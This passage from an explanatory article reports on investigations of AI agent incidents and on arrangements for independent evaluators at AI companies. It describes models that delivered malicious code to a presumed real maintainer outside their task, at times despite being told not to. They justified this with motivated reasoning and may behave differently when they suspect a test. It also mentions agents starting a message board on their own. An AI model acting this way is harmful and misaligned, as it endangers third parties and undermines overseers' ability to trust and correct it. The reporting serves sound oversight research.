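Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. Models on long tasks work from a summary of their earlier progress, so the researchers edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue with a simulated internet or asked it about the maintainer.

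When given about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. It still attacked in every sample, even when given all 16 pieces. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack with poor evidence. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding tools, which many human programmers also use. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a pattern they call motivated reasoning.

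They also wanted to know whether the incident was a one-off, so they built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of runs. The researchers found a problem in models from two companies by studying one harmless event in depth.

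The results for newer models are hard to interpret. Later Claude models attacked much less often, but they also suspected far more often that somebody was testing their alignment, so they may behave differently when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fake. The study also covered only hacking challenges, so it doesn't show how the models behave in other work.

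AISI's researchers suspect that training to complete tasks encouraged the motivated reasoning, but they lacked the training information needed to test this. Anthropic had that information for its own incidents but could not identify a single root cause. It found that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. A root-cause investigation can therefore lead to a better model even if it doesn't fully explain the incidents.

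### METR's proposal

On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with outsiders leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behavior, whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned fix dealt with the cause. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changed. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing the results of narrower inquiries sooner.

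This would help most after an event that everyone already considers serious. A company could follow the proposal, investigate the Hugging Face attack thoroughly and still ignore the message board its agents had started in May. To catch early signs like that, it would also have to investigate some anomalies that do not look serious, for example a few chosen at random.

Independent investigators also need records that aren't public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* argues that existing incident reports rely largely on public information, which leaves out a model's written reasoning and other records needed to find a cause. Outside investigators can get those records only if a company gives them access.

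### What outside evaluators may see and publish

METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR's staff can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with them. Researchers from METR and Redwood had only six days for their work at OpenAI.

Both companies have since let evaluators work inside their offices on broader questions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team on October 15. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information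 but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope.

| | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Known staffing and length | Six people | Apollo Research: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
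| Company's power over reports | Can require redactions, but has no veto | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Right to explain limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether they affected its findings | Apollo Research can describe the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

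A fixed scope limits an evaluator to questions someone thought of beforehand. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and reward hacking. That review could expose a poor test, but it would be unlikely to uncover a message board that no test was designed to detect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a wider scope, including whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control during internal use. Apollo would be more likely to find the board, but might reasonably decide that agents asking one another for a missing file were not subverting anything. An evaluator with access like an employee's could ask about the board simply because it was odd.

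An evaluator with broad access may still be unable to publish the evidence it sees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much was missing, so readers know they are relying largely on METR's judgment. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Other researchers would struggle to repeat an assessment if they couldn't see most of the evidence behind it.
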